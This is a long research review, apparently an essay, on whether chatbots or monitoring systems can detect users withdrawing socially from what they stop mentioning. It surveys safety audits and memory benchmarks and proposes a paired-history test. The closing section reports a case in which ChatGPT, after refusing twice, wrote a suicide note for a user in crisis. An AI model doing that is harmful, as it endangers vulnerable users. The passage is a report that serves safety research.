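|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 391,562 messages from 19 people | 1.5 million conversations from about a week | 20,000 conversations from two separate months |
| What the model labelled | One message | One conversation | One conversation |
| Earlier text available to it | Three preceding messages | Nothing from other conversations | Summaries and earlier sessions, as background only |
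| Closest label to withdrawal | The user expresses isolation | Vulnerability, which can include social isolation | No meaningful relationships or support |
| Could absence or contraction register? | No | No | Not without a sign in the current session |

#### Delusional spirals

The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues had all shown signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel. The researchers read the logs and developed 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and ten for the user's. The codes cover flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, suicide and violence, delusional content, and the user's mental health.

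A version of Google's Gemini then applied the codes to every message. It agreed with the majority of human annotators moderately well (a kappa of 0.57), about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.61). It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

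The isolation code applies when users explicitly say they feel alone, alienated or emotionally disconnected, so it would cover "I feel cut off from everyone" but not six months without mentioning anybody. Three preceding messages may help a model interpret a pronoun or a joke, but are far too few to establish a baseline.

The logs are much better suited to the question than the codes. They average about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. A researcher could sort each person's conversations by subject and date, then check whether family, work and hobbies disappeared as the delusional theories took over. But Moore and colleagues set out to describe what happens in harmful conversations and excluded logs that showed no delusions. Without a comparison group, a researcher couldn't tell from these logs whether such narrowing is more common among people in delusional spirals than among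 people with an absorbing new hobby.

#### Disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might leave people with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from none to severe for three forms of it and for four circumstances that might make it worse.

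Two of those circumstances, attachment and vulnerability, are fairly close to withdrawal. Attachment counts as moderate when the chatbot takes the place of a relationship, such as when a user writes "you understand me better than anyone". Vulnerability can include social isolation. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. A user with no vulnerability is stable and has adequate support.

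It is unclear how a model should rate support when the user mentions no one. A calm request for advice on insomnia contains no evidence of loneliness, so the model would probably rate Nora's vulnerability as none or mild. That rating would be reasonable for one conversation, but fifteen such ratings would give no sign that her friends had gone.

Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, and they chose the four circumstances partly because one transcript could reveal them. The study therefore could not detect absence or contraction. Even if they had linked each user's conversations, eight days of data would include only about five of Nora's sessions.

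The study does examine change over a longer period, using conversations on which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations over that period. This is a trend across a population, and the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed, so it can't show that any individual came to rely on Claude more or saw friends less.

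#### Earlier sessions as background

The audit of Ash is the most informative of the three here because its LLM judge received the user's history. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The judge read each conversation four times and decided whether it contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The history consisted of summaries of the user's background and text from previous sessions.

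But the researchers told the judge to use earlier sessions "for background only" and to evaluate only what came after the marker for the start of the current session. They also told it that a flag is probably unjustified if the current session would not be concerning by itself. The judge may use the history to interpret a current statement. For example, if a user writes that they still feel the same way, earlier sessions can show what that feeling was.

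The rule helps prevent false alarms, which the instructions describe as deeply harmful to users' trust. Without it, someone who was suicidal in March might trigger a flag in every cheerful conversation afterwards. But the rule also prevents the judge from flagging a session because of what the user has stopped mentioning. Even if the judge received all 40 of Nora's early sessions and detected that Ines appears in 12 of them and in none of the later ones, it would still have to leave a session about sleep unflagged.

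The judge's list of indirect signs includes flatness when discussing serious subjects and a lack of meaningful relationships, but each counts only if it appears in the current session. The judge could therefore detect that someone sounds detached, but the rule doesn't let it flag them for sounding more detached than they did in earlier sessions.

The system performed well on what people did write. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal or self-harm content that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's answers. They found relevant content in six, and the judge had flagged all six plus five others. With so few cases, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Four of the study's six authors work for the company that makes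 Ash.

These figures can't measure how often the system missed risk that showed only in what users stopped saying. The clinicians used the same definition of suicidal and self-harm content as the rest of the audit, so if a user had stopped mentioning everyone they knew, a "no" for that session would count as correct.

The audit also suggests how much work a weaker signal would create. In September, clinicians reviewed conversations that the classifier had not detected but the judge had flagged at least once in four readings. They confirmed only 45 of 276. By December, the researchers required three flags out of four because the clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms. Treating silence as a sign of risk would probably produce many more false alarms, since most people regularly stop mentioning things.

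In one case, a user explained a private code to the chatbot Ash, in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and colours stood for levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed the meaning, but Ash connected the message to the earlier explanation and offered crisis resources. To notice that something had disappeared from the conversation, Ash would have to start from the earlier messages and find that nothing in the present corresponds to them.

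#### Reading only the chatbot's side

The detectors in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* look for eight risky behaviours in the chatbot's replies and use the user's messages only as context. One behaviour is the chatbot presenting itself as better than human relationships or as a substitute for them. The Microsoft researchers chose this approach because harm depends on personal circumstances that a monitoring system can't detect, while developers can control what their model writes.

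Averaged over the eight behaviours, about 86% of the best system's flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the real cases. It could detect a chatbot that encouraged Nora to confide in it instead of Ines. But if Nora stopped mentioning Ines while the chatbot kept giving sensible advice about sleep, the system would have nothing to flag.

### A taxonomy of overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) looks more directly at people who come to depend on a chatbot. It analyses conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, which both let people talk to an artificial companion. Removing transcripts that consisted only of role-play left 114, from 110 adults.

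One study of companion chatbot transcripts classified how people rely on a companion separately from the resulting harms. Its taxonomy has 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. Three to five annotators coded each transcript message by message. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and at least one harm in 10.5%.

The code closest to isolation, "no need talk others", marks explicit displacement of human contact. Annotators found it only five times, each in a different transcript. They twice found loneliness resulting from the relationship with the chatbot. The only harm they found to anyone's wider social life was a divorce.

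These findings don't show that companions rarely displace friends. Someone who sees less of their friends may not have noticed, and has no particular reason to mention it to a chatbot. Most of the histories were also too short to show a change. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours and two sessions. A few ran for months, but Nguyen and colleagues coded what each message expressed and did not compare topics from early in a history with later ones.

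They also tested whether three open-weight language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically, giving them up to five messages on either side for context. At least one version of the detector did satisfactorily on 12 of the behaviours. No version found any of the five cases of "no need talk others". That is too few cases to establish much, since a detector that normally caught 45% of them would still miss all five about one time in 20. But the result shows that even open statements of this kind are not yet easy to detect.

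Annotators counted a harm only if something in the dialogue linked it to the chatbot, and they treated loneliness from unrelated events as part of the person's circumstances. That rule makes sense in a study of what companion chatbots do to people, but it leaves another gap. A system meant to notice that Nora is in trouble would need a broader rule, because her isolation would matter just as much if it came from a new job or from depression.

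Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring and combined patterns rather than isolated signals. That would improve on judging single messages, but their patterns consist of things that users repeatedly write. Detecting contraction would also require counting what users write less often.

### What becomes secondary

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) comes closest to defining dependence as contraction. The study analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, apparently written by teenagers. One user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using a chatbot almost every day. The researchers comment that dependence here was a matter of "what became secondary to it" and not only of how often the person used the chatbot.

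This idea has practical advantages over counting hours. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes instead of seeing their only friend may be worse off than one who chats for two hours a day and still plays in a band. The idea also resembles the clinical concept of constriction, in which other parts of a person's life disappear.

The posts contain other descriptions of displacement. One user wrote that real people now struggled to meet the expectations the chatbot had set. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. These accounts suggest how a companion might draw someone away from other people through comparison or a sense of obligation, without telling them to stay at home.

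The posts can't show how common these problems are, because the search gave extra weight to posts that mentioned both attachment and social problems. A language model classified the writers as teenagers based on clues such as references to parents and exams. The sample also leaves out anyone who withdrew but never posted about it.

The definition would be even harder to apply to a chatbot history, which doesn't show how the person spends the rest of the day. Unlike the Reddit cases, Nora's shows no sign that the chatbot is taking up more of her time, since she uses it about as often in her later period as in her earlier one.

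### Statements and silences

In all these studies, the evidence that someone has withdrawn is something the person wrote. Silence supports different conclusions from a written statement, so the studies are not necessarily progress towards detecting absence.

| What the history contains | What it supports | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|
| "I see my friends less since I started talking to you" | The user reports a change and suspects a cause | Recognise one sentence |
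| "I feel alone" | The user feels alone now, perhaps for the first time or perhaps as always | Recognise one sentence, then check earlier sessions to see whether the feeling is new |
| No friend mentioned in fifteen sessions | The user has not written about friends | Compare the sessions with a baseline, then seek evidence from outside the text |

Statements are at least claims about the person's life, even if they can be wrong, as when someone blames a chatbot for a friendship that was already ending or exaggerates on a bad night. A program that labelled both statements and silences as "social withdrawal" would therefore make the silences look like much stronger evidence than they are.

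Good results on statements also don't show that a detector can recognize risk from what people leave out. A detector that found every sentence expressing loneliness in the donated companion chats would still find none in Nora's history. People who write such sentences may differ from those who don't, since they have noticed the problem and are willing to discuss it.

### Does using a chatbot lead to withdrawal?

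If heavy chatbot use made people withdraw, the amount of use might be a warning sign even without any statement from the user. The evidence is mixed and mostly self-reported. Morrin and colleagues cite surveys in which heavier use may be linked to worse mental health. Nguyen and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide alleges that he had become attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from offline activities.

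Loneliness could be a cause or an effect of chatbot use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites research in which people turned to artificial companions because they were lonely, and continued use then seemed to deepen their disconnection from others. A survey taken at one moment can't separate loneliness that led someone to a chatbot from any loneliness the chatbot caused.

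Suh and colleagues followed the same people for longer. In 2024, 149 adults took part in a five-week experiment. Some used chatbots as they normally would, while others had to talk to one for at least ten minutes a day about topics such as stress and personal struggles. The second group became more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported becoming more dependent. A year later, 114 of the participants answered another survey about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life.

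The researchers compared these answers with the participants' earlier reasons for using AI.

| Reason for using AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Escape | Avoiding stress or responsibility |
| Social | Relieving loneliness |
| Entertainment | Enjoyment or diversion |
| Instrumental | Finding information or improving a skill |

People who scored higher on any of the four reasons for using AI tended to report more problematic use a year later. What they used AI for, especially managing their feelings or working through difficulties, explained most of this link, while how often they used it explained much less. Even for people with practical reasons, emotional use accounted for almost all of the link.

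This is a reason not to rely on the number of sessions as a warning sign. Suh and colleagues suggest that companies could infer emotional use from their logs and watch for a drift towards it. Nora's move from work and music to insomnia might be such a drift. She might equally be asking practical questions about caffeine and earplugs, so counting subjects would not be enough to tell which.

The study is limited as evidence on withdrawal. It measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when they reported their reasons. It also relied on self-reports from a small group. Problematic use isn't the same as seeing fewer people. The behavioural addiction frameworks the study draws on include losing interest in activities a person used to enjoy, which is a form of contraction, but they also include preoccupation and loss of control. Loneliness at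 the start of the study did not reliably predict problematic use, which counts slightly against the idea that lonely people are most likely to get into difficulty.

None of this research tracked people's social lives alongside their conversations. Morrin and colleagues propose linking donated transcripts to health records. This would help establish which conversations precede a hospital admission, but it would be less useful for studying withdrawal, because health records seldom show when somebody last saw a friend.

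## How could this ability be tested?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a language model detects that someone has stopped mentioning a friend. The closest tests measure long-term memory, and they already contain many of the parts such a test would need, including long invented histories and people who change without announcing it.

### What memory benchmarks measure

A long-term memory benchmark gives a model a long series of conversations with one user, then asks questions about that user. Most questions in older benchmarks ask for a fact. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) calculated that 94% of the questions in LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark, need evidence from at most two earlier sessions.

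The Memora benchmark follows ten invented professionals whose tastes and plans keep changing, and the user has to express each change in conversation. Three language models check every conversation and reject it unless the planned change appears in the text. One of the changes is a gradual loss of interest in a favourite film director. If the user just never mentioned the director again, the conversation would be rejected.

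The scoring also rewards something other than noticing. Each answer must include certain current facts and leave out certain outdated ones:

score = max(0, share of current facts included − λ × share of outdated facts wrongly used)

Here λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts checked. Suppose a film recommendation should reflect three current tastes and avoid one old one. An answer that reflects all three but also relies on the old taste scores 1 − ¼, or 0.75. A chatbot that dropped the old taste without saying so would score 1. By the same logic, a chatbot that stopped mentioning Ines as soon as Nora did would also score 1.

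Even so, the task is hard. On histories covering three months, the best scores out of 100 were 41 for recalling facts, 53 for recommendations and 11 for questions that required combining several facts. The histories are also far denser than real ones, with about 22 sessions a day, so fifteen sessions without a friend's name would span less than a day. Memora does not cover social relationships.

DiMoBench, introduced in *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to social withdrawal. It has five dialogues of 350 turns in which a person's attitude slowly reverses. One character, Mike, enjoys karaoke and parties for the first 200 turns, then starts making excuses when friends invite him, but never says that he has changed. A longer version has 1,050 turns and three such drifts per person, including changes in social style and exercise habits.

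The evidence is still something Mike says, because he can only turn down an invitation by mentioning it. The questions also point to the answer. One mentions that Mike used to like lively places and asks whether he still does. After the reversal, the best memory system answered 84% of questions correctly and the weakest 54%. However, the 1,000 questions in the shorter version concern only five reversals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated questions would.

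The best system, which Zhong and colleagues designed, lets silence weaken only its own guesses. A guess such as "Mike may be tired of parties" loses about 94% of its weight after ten turns without support. Established facts keep their weight until a new message contradicts them, so "Ines is a close friend" would keep its full weight for as long as Nora didn't mention her.

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into operations such as remembering, updating and forgetting. Forgetting here means dropping something at the user's request, such as a temporary password. Every operation must rest on an exact quotation from the user, which makes the answers easy to check but excludes silence, since there is nothing to quote. The results suggest that the ability to follow a series of changes is fragile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 95% of questions about such series correctly when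 the evidence came just before the question, but 83% when it was scattered through a history of about 61,000 tokens.

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) often uses evidence that the user never mentions, such as pet supplies at the edge of several photographs or a cat in the background of voice messages. One model that received the whole history, with pictures and sounds described in words, answered 77% of questions correctly when the evidence was stated or prominent and 38% when it was in the background. People reading the history as text got 83% in both cases. However, these clues matter because they recur, and no question depends on noticing that one has stopped, such as the cat no longer being heard.

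Two other benchmarks help show where models go wrong. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses generated six-month histories in which a life event changes what a user wants. For instance, a woman who enjoyed philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The best of 25 models chose the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points, so they could evidently use the information when it was explicit.

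*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested each change in three ways. Suppose a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers ask whether the user still cycles, then request a bicycle maintenance plan as if nothing had happened, and finally ask for a commuting plan with no hint. The best model got 55.2% right overall.

| Benchmark | Size | What reveals the change | Must a model notice a disappearance unprompted? |
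|---|---|---|---|
| Memora, by Uddin and colleagues | 10 users, 600 questions | The user expresses it | No; leaving the old interest out is enough |
| DiMoBench, by Zhong and colleagues | 5 users, 1,000 questions | Plans, excuses and reactions | No; the questions name the subject |
| MemOps, by Hao and colleagues | 403 conversations, 2,006 questions | Corrections, requests and other clues from the user | No; the evidence is always a quotation |
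| CUE-Mem, by Hu and colleagues | 20 users, 2,674 questions | Statements, or recurring sights and sounds | No; the clues recur and do not vanish |
| HorizonBench, by Li, Paranjape and colleagues | 360 users, 4,245 questions | A life event the user mentions | No; the model chooses between written replies |
| STALE, by Chao, Bai and colleagues | 400 scenarios, 1,200 questions | A later remark that rules out an earlier fact | No, although a third of the questions give no hint of the change |

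Other researchers have come close to testing this ability but have not tested it directly. Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, store records of how a user's circumstances changed, but each of their 800 questions is only about the old circumstances or the new ones. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) includes questions about change over time that require a model to combine evidence from many sessions.

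### Tests of slow decline

Health researchers have built tests that require detecting the change itself. *Cogniscope* (Farooque, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) simulates cognitive decline in 200 people over 200 days. Each simulated person watches five short videos a day and answers questions about them. At different times, they move from a healthy state through mild impairment towards severe dementia. As they decline, they watch less of each video, respond more slowly, press "like" less often, and go from logging in two or three times a day to less than once every two days.

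A program is given only the record up to a certain day and must decide whether decline has begun. The main measures are the number of days between the simulated onset and the first detection, and performance at fixed false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Fixing the rate prevents a program from appearing to detect decline quickly by raising alarms constantly. Farooque and colleagues also suggest harder versions in which some days are missing or the test includes kinds of people the program has not been exposed to.

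With all the signals available, a program classified the simulated states perfectly. Response time alone would be enough to tell them apart, because simulated healthy people take 4–6 seconds to respond, those with mild impairment 7–10 and those with early dementia 11–14. Farooque and colleagues treat the perfect score as a check that the simulator works and don't claim clinical validity. Their simulated people also never recover or fluctuate, which would make a gradual change easier to recognise.

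Li, He and Wu (2026), in *LongCounsel-8*, applied a similar idea to depression. They generated 7,749 series of five counselling sessions, fixing the simulated client's score on the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire, before each session. None of the five existing methods they tested estimated changes in score better than a baseline that always predicted no change. The methods detected at most 40% of the occasions when a client crossed the usual screening cutoff of 10 points.

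A program can estimate each session's score fairly accurately and still misjudge the change between sessions. If a client goes from 14 to 9 and the program estimates 12 and then 11, each estimate is off by only two points, but the program reports an improvement of one point instead of five and misses that the client crossed the threshold. Giving the methods earlier sessions reduced their average error in change, mainly because they then predicted smaller changes. They also missed more improvements. A test of absence therefore needs a baseline that never reports a change, and it must count missed changes separately from average error.

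### A proposal: paired histories

The following proposed design combines parts of these benchmarks. It tests only whether a model notices a change in the text, not whether the change means danger.

Each test item would be a set of histories about one invented person, for example Nora. Each history would have 40 early sessions and 40 later ones. The early sessions would be identical across the set, and the later ones would differ only in how they treat one subject, such as her friend Ines.

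| Version | What happens in the later sessions | Correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Nora mentions Ines about as often as before | No change |
| Silent fade | Mentions of Ines die out without comment | Ines has faded, with no reason given |
| Explained fade | Nora says once that Ines is travelling until spring and has no phone signal, then mentions of Ines die out | Ines has faded, for a stated harmless reason |
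| Stated loss | Mentions die out, and Nora says once that she no longer sees Ines | Ines has faded, and Nora has said so |

The version with a stated loss borrows from HorizonBench. If a model does well on that version but badly on the one with a silent fade, it can read the history and understand the subject, so it probably struggles with the silence itself. The version with an explained fade tests whether a model considers the reason for the fade or only counts names.

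Writers would create the silent fade from the stable history by replacing sentences about Ines with equally long sentences about the session's other topics. They would also replace the same number of unrelated sentences in the stable history. Otherwise, a model might detect the editing, a shorter text or fewer sessions instead of the fade. The pairs would resemble the medical notes that Fox and colleagues used. The model would receive only one history at a time.

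The fade should vary in speed. If Nora mentions Ines in a share p of her early sessions, and the fade lasts L sessions, a simple rule for the share at session t of the fade is:

share at session t = p × (1 − t ÷ L)

With p at 30%, the stable version would contain about 12 mentions in 40 later sessions. A sudden disappearance would leave none, and a fade over 20 sessions would leave about three, all in the first half. Some versions should also include one late mention of Ines, such as a memory of a concert with her, to catch models that check only whether the name appears.

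Researchers could adapt the same sets to the other signals. To test for contraction, a writer would gradually reduce several subjects at the same time and expand the remaining ones to keep the sessions the same length. To test for flattening, the writer would keep the facts and subjects of each later session and make only the wording more uniform. These should be separate tests, since a model that detects a missing name may be unable to detect a loss of humour.

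Testers should also run each model twice, once with the complete history and once with only what a chatbot's memory would supply. In a similar comparison by Hao and colleagues, the same model answered 85% of questions correctly when a search returned whole sessions, but 62% when it returned single turns. Testers should also run a program that simply counts names. If it outperforms the language model, a company that wants to detect absence should probably start with the program.

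### Three levels of prompting

A model may be able to find a disappearance when someone points to it but never check for one unprompted, so the test should produce three separate scores.

| Level | What the model receives after the history | What counts as noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A question about whether Nora still mentions Ines as often, and whether she gives a reason | The model reports the fade and the lack of a reason |
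| General | A request to name up to three unexplained changes in what Nora writes about | Ines is one of the three |
| Unprompted | Nora's next message, asking which earplugs to buy | The model brings up the disappearance in its reply or in a private note |

The limit of three changes prevents a model from succeeding by listing every change, since any long history contains dozens. Each level needs a fresh copy of the conversation so that a direct question doesn't reveal the answer to a later one. Chao, Bai and colleagues took the same precaution.

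A low score is harder to interpret at the unprompted level than on the commuting question. A plan that tells someone with a broken leg to cycle is wrong, but good advice on earplugs may be complete without mentioning Ines. A low score could therefore mean that the model didn't notice, or that it noticed and thought it better not to say. To help separate these possibilities, the model could write a private note after any conversation, which only researchers would read. The instructions for the note must not mention missing people, because that would prompt the model to look for them.

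There is some evidence that a model can recognise a problem without responding to it appropriately. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), versions of GPT-5.1 came to treat a user's beliefs as a clinical matter, but they kept the same directive tone and did not recommend professional help.

### A scoring example

Suppose we run the test on a model using 100 sets of histories, each about a different person. A flag means the model reports an unexplained fade in the chosen subject. These results are invented.

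| Level | Flags on silent fades | Flags on stable histories | Difference | Flags on explained fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90 | 10 | 80 points | 40 |
| General | 45 | 15 | 30 points | 20 |
| Unprompted | 6 | 2 | 4 points | 3 |

The difference is the main score. A model that flagged everything would catch all 100 silent fades but also flag all 100 stable histories, so it would score zero. The model in the table is good at checking a subject that somebody names and much worse when it has to choose the subject. Its 40 flags on explained fades show that it often overlooks the reason for the fade, even when the question asks for one.

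The unprompted result may be luck. If the six flags on silent fades and the two on stable histories all came from different sets, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. Unprompted remarks will probably be rare, so this level needs many more than 100 sets. The sets should also concern different people, because a thousand questions about five people could mostly measure how well the model handled those five stories.

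To measure delay, researchers would stop the history after every fifth later session and ask the model again. Suppose Nora abruptly stops mentioning Ines after session 40. At her old rate of 30%, nine sessions in a row without a mention would happen by chance 4% of the time, so a program that tracks only mentions of Ines could flag the change at the check after session 50. If the model first flags it after session 60, it is ten sessions slower than the program, or about 15 days at the pace of the volunteers in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Delay has to be measured from when the fade begins, whereas ERDE measures it from the person's first message.

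Asking repeatedly also creates more chances for a false alarm. Forty later sessions would include eight checks, and a model with an independent 5% false-alarm rate at each check would flag 34% of stable histories at least once. Researchers should therefore set the false-alarm rate for the whole history, then compare detection delays. Missed fades have no delay to average, so the results should show the share of fades each model had detected by each check.

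### Can simulated people go quiet?

Simulated people tend to reveal their problems because their creators need them to. The clients in LongCounsel-8 show their symptoms through behaviour that the researchers tested in advance. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, recognises that risk can emerge gradually, but it emerges through what the person says about things like hopelessness and isolation. A language model told to play someone who is withdrawing will probably mention being lonely, and a test built on its messages would then measure how well a system detects explicit statements.

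One precaution is to keep the plot from the model that writes the messages. Its prompt would list the subjects for each session without mentioning that Ines is about to disappear. Farooque and colleagues similarly hid each simulated person's cognitive state from the model that wrote that person's text. As a further check, a judge could read single later sessions from the stable and faded histories, without the rest of the history. If the judge could tell from tone alone which kind of history each came from, the writers would have to revise the sessions.

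Realism is harder to check. Li, He and Wu asked a language model to distinguish excerpts of real counselling from synthetic ones. It was right 69–74% of the time for their two larger datasets, compared with 83% for older synthetic collections, so their data is more realistic but still often distinguishable. Real counselling may also be the wrong standard. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses authentic counselling conversations but acknowledges that people may disclose different things to a chatbot. Nora, for example, might talk about her life with a counsellor but ask a chatbot only for advice on earplugs.

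Synthetic histories also reflect their writers' assumptions about how people get into trouble. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, had GPT-5.2 write 50 virtual patients, each with a psychological weak point and a 20-round plan for raising the pressure on a chatbot. The same model then played the patients and judged the replies. This suits a study of when chatbots overstep their role, but every patient gets into difficulty by saying more rather than less. The patients' behaviour also affected the result, with chatbots first overstepping after an average of 9.2 turns when patients followed a fixed script and 4.6 when they adapted to the replies.

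The paired histories would have the same weakness if their label were "at risk". That label would depend on someone's judgment that losing touch with one friend is dangerous, and models would score well by matching that judgment. The label should therefore be "mentions of Ines fade", which is true because the histories are written that way. Real data could still make the fades more natural. Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks and found that 17.5% of planned life events were followed by a large shift in several related preferences, then used a similar rate in their simulator. Researchers could similarly measure how often people or topics disappear from ordinary chatbot histories, how quickly they do so, and how often they return.

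The finished histories, or at least some of them, should stay private. *K-Bench* makes this point about its own materials, because developers may otherwise train models on the test or tune their products to it.

### Clinicians as judges

Clinicians could judge which fades they would want to ask about, but they may disagree, and a simple percentage can understate how much. Suppose two clinicians each read the same 100 histories and mark 20 as worrying. If they agree on 80 histories, they have only ten worrying cases in common, and they could reach 68% agreement by marking 20 at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

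Disagreement would not affect the scores for noticing, because the researchers know which subjects they removed, but it would limit any claim that a model's concern was appropriate. Clinicians should also take the noticing test, without knowing which histories contain a fade. Researchers could then tell whether a model that misses most gradual fades in 80 sessions is failing a task that people find easy or one that experienced readers also fail.

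### Donated conversations and repeated questionnaires

Measuring how often a real person's silence precedes trouble requires real conversations, not invented histories, and a separate record of how the person was doing. Li, He and Wu write that datasets seldom include both, because studies that repeat depression questionnaires usually collect no dialogue, and collections of counselling dialogue usually lack a score for each session.

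*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest existing dataset. Of the 70 people who consented to record their meals, work, exercise and other activities on a phone, 42 contributed between 28 and 44 days of data. Participants also labelled their moods, answered 100 questions about their preferences and marked moments when they would have welcomed help from an assistant. The data are activity logs rather than conversations with a chatbot, and about half of the released events are synthetic additions. Few people use a chatbot often enough for a month of their conversations to provide both a baseline and a later period to compare with it.

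To study absence, researchers could recruit several hundred chatbot users for six months or more. Participants would donate their chat histories and complete the PHQ-8 every two weeks, the period it covers. They would also report how often they had seen friends and what activities they had given up. Researchers could then test whether people have stopped seeing the friends they stop mentioning, and whether either change comes before a rise of five points or more in PHQ-8 score, which Li, He and Wu treat as clinically meaningful. The PHQ-8 has no item on self-harm, so the study would need a separate question about it and a plan for responding to the answers.

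At the end of the study, researchers could show participants the subjects they had come to mention less and ask why. Only the participants can say whether a friend moved away, a project finished or they stopped answering messages. Asking earlier might prompt them to write about those subjects again. Even the regular questionnaires might do this to some extent, so one group could answer them less often for comparison.

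Several hundred people may still be too few to measure the detection rate precisely. If 30 of 300 participants became clearly worse and a program had flagged 15 of them beforehand, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 31% and 69%. The people who withdraw most may also stop answering questionnaires, so the researchers would need permission to phone them to avoid losing many of the outcomes the study was designed to observe.

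## When is a silence harmless, and what should a system do about a suspicion?

Even a program that noticed every dropped topic would mostly flag people who are fine, because people often stop mentioning things for harmless reasons. Before choosing how it should respond, its designers need some idea of how often a silence means trouble and how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### Ordinary reasons for going quiet

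| Cause | What the history might look like | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A solved problem | Nora asks about a dispute with her landlord for a month, then never again | The last session on the subject ends with an answer or a thank-you |
| A new use for the chatbot | One practical subject crowds out the rest | The change follows a new job, a new gadget or a new product feature |
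| A move to another app | Work disappears overnight | One category stops at once and the others carry on as before |
| A wish for privacy | "Ines" becomes "a friend" | The people are still there without their names |
| Recovery | Sessions about panic attacks stop | Other subjects return or grow |
| A drift in writing style | Messages become tidier and more alike | The new phrasing resembles the chatbot's own |

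These checks can make a harmless explanation more likely, but they can't confirm that the silence is harmless, because someone can win a dispute with a landlord and lose touch with their friends in the same week.

News about a chatbot company could cause many silences at once. In September 2026, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. If thousands of users responded by no longer naming their friends, a program would register thousands of disappearances with a single cause. Comparing Nora with other users over the same dates could reveal a shared cause, but not her own private decision to be more careful.

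Recovery is hard to distinguish from risk because it can produce every signal at once. A man who used to write about panic attacks every night and now asks for a recipe once a week has dropped a subject, narrowed his range and lost most of the emotion in his writing. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety research should follow people's use of AI over time, but they warn against treating every change in a user as harm. A useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. They say anyone who claims harm should specify the bad outcome and show how it relates to the use of AI.

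Style drift could explain flattening. People pick up habits from those they talk to, and a heavy user might pick up a chatbot's. A program could check this by removing any text Nora had pasted in, then measuring whether her messages were becoming more similar to the chatbot's replies. Style drift doesn't fit her case well, because chatbots tend to write in full, orderly sentences and she has moved to "awake again, tired". She may simply have learned that short messages get the same answers as long ones.

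### Silent to whom?

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows how much a person's silence can depend on who is listening. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes it largely through her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Rottenberg was 29 and had left her job as a public health policy analyst in 2024. That autumn she moved in with her parents and complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which they attributed to her job search. Around Thanksgiving she first used the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents and best friend had not known how bad things were, and her therapist had not known that she was suicidal.

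Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to set it up as a therapist called Harry. She had told it plainly about her suicidal thoughts, but what she told her family contained very few explicit signs of danger.

For Nora the same fact could be reassuring, because the friends missing from her conversations may be the people she confides in.

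Rottenberg's log was also varied. She mostly used ChatGPT as a personal assistant, to find recipes, edit her CV and suggest names for a puppy. A program that checked only whether the range of subjects was narrow might have found nothing unusual.

In this case Rottenberg stated the danger, and the failure was in the response. ChatGPT answered her with a six-step plan that included finding a therapist and calling a crisis line. It later refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind.

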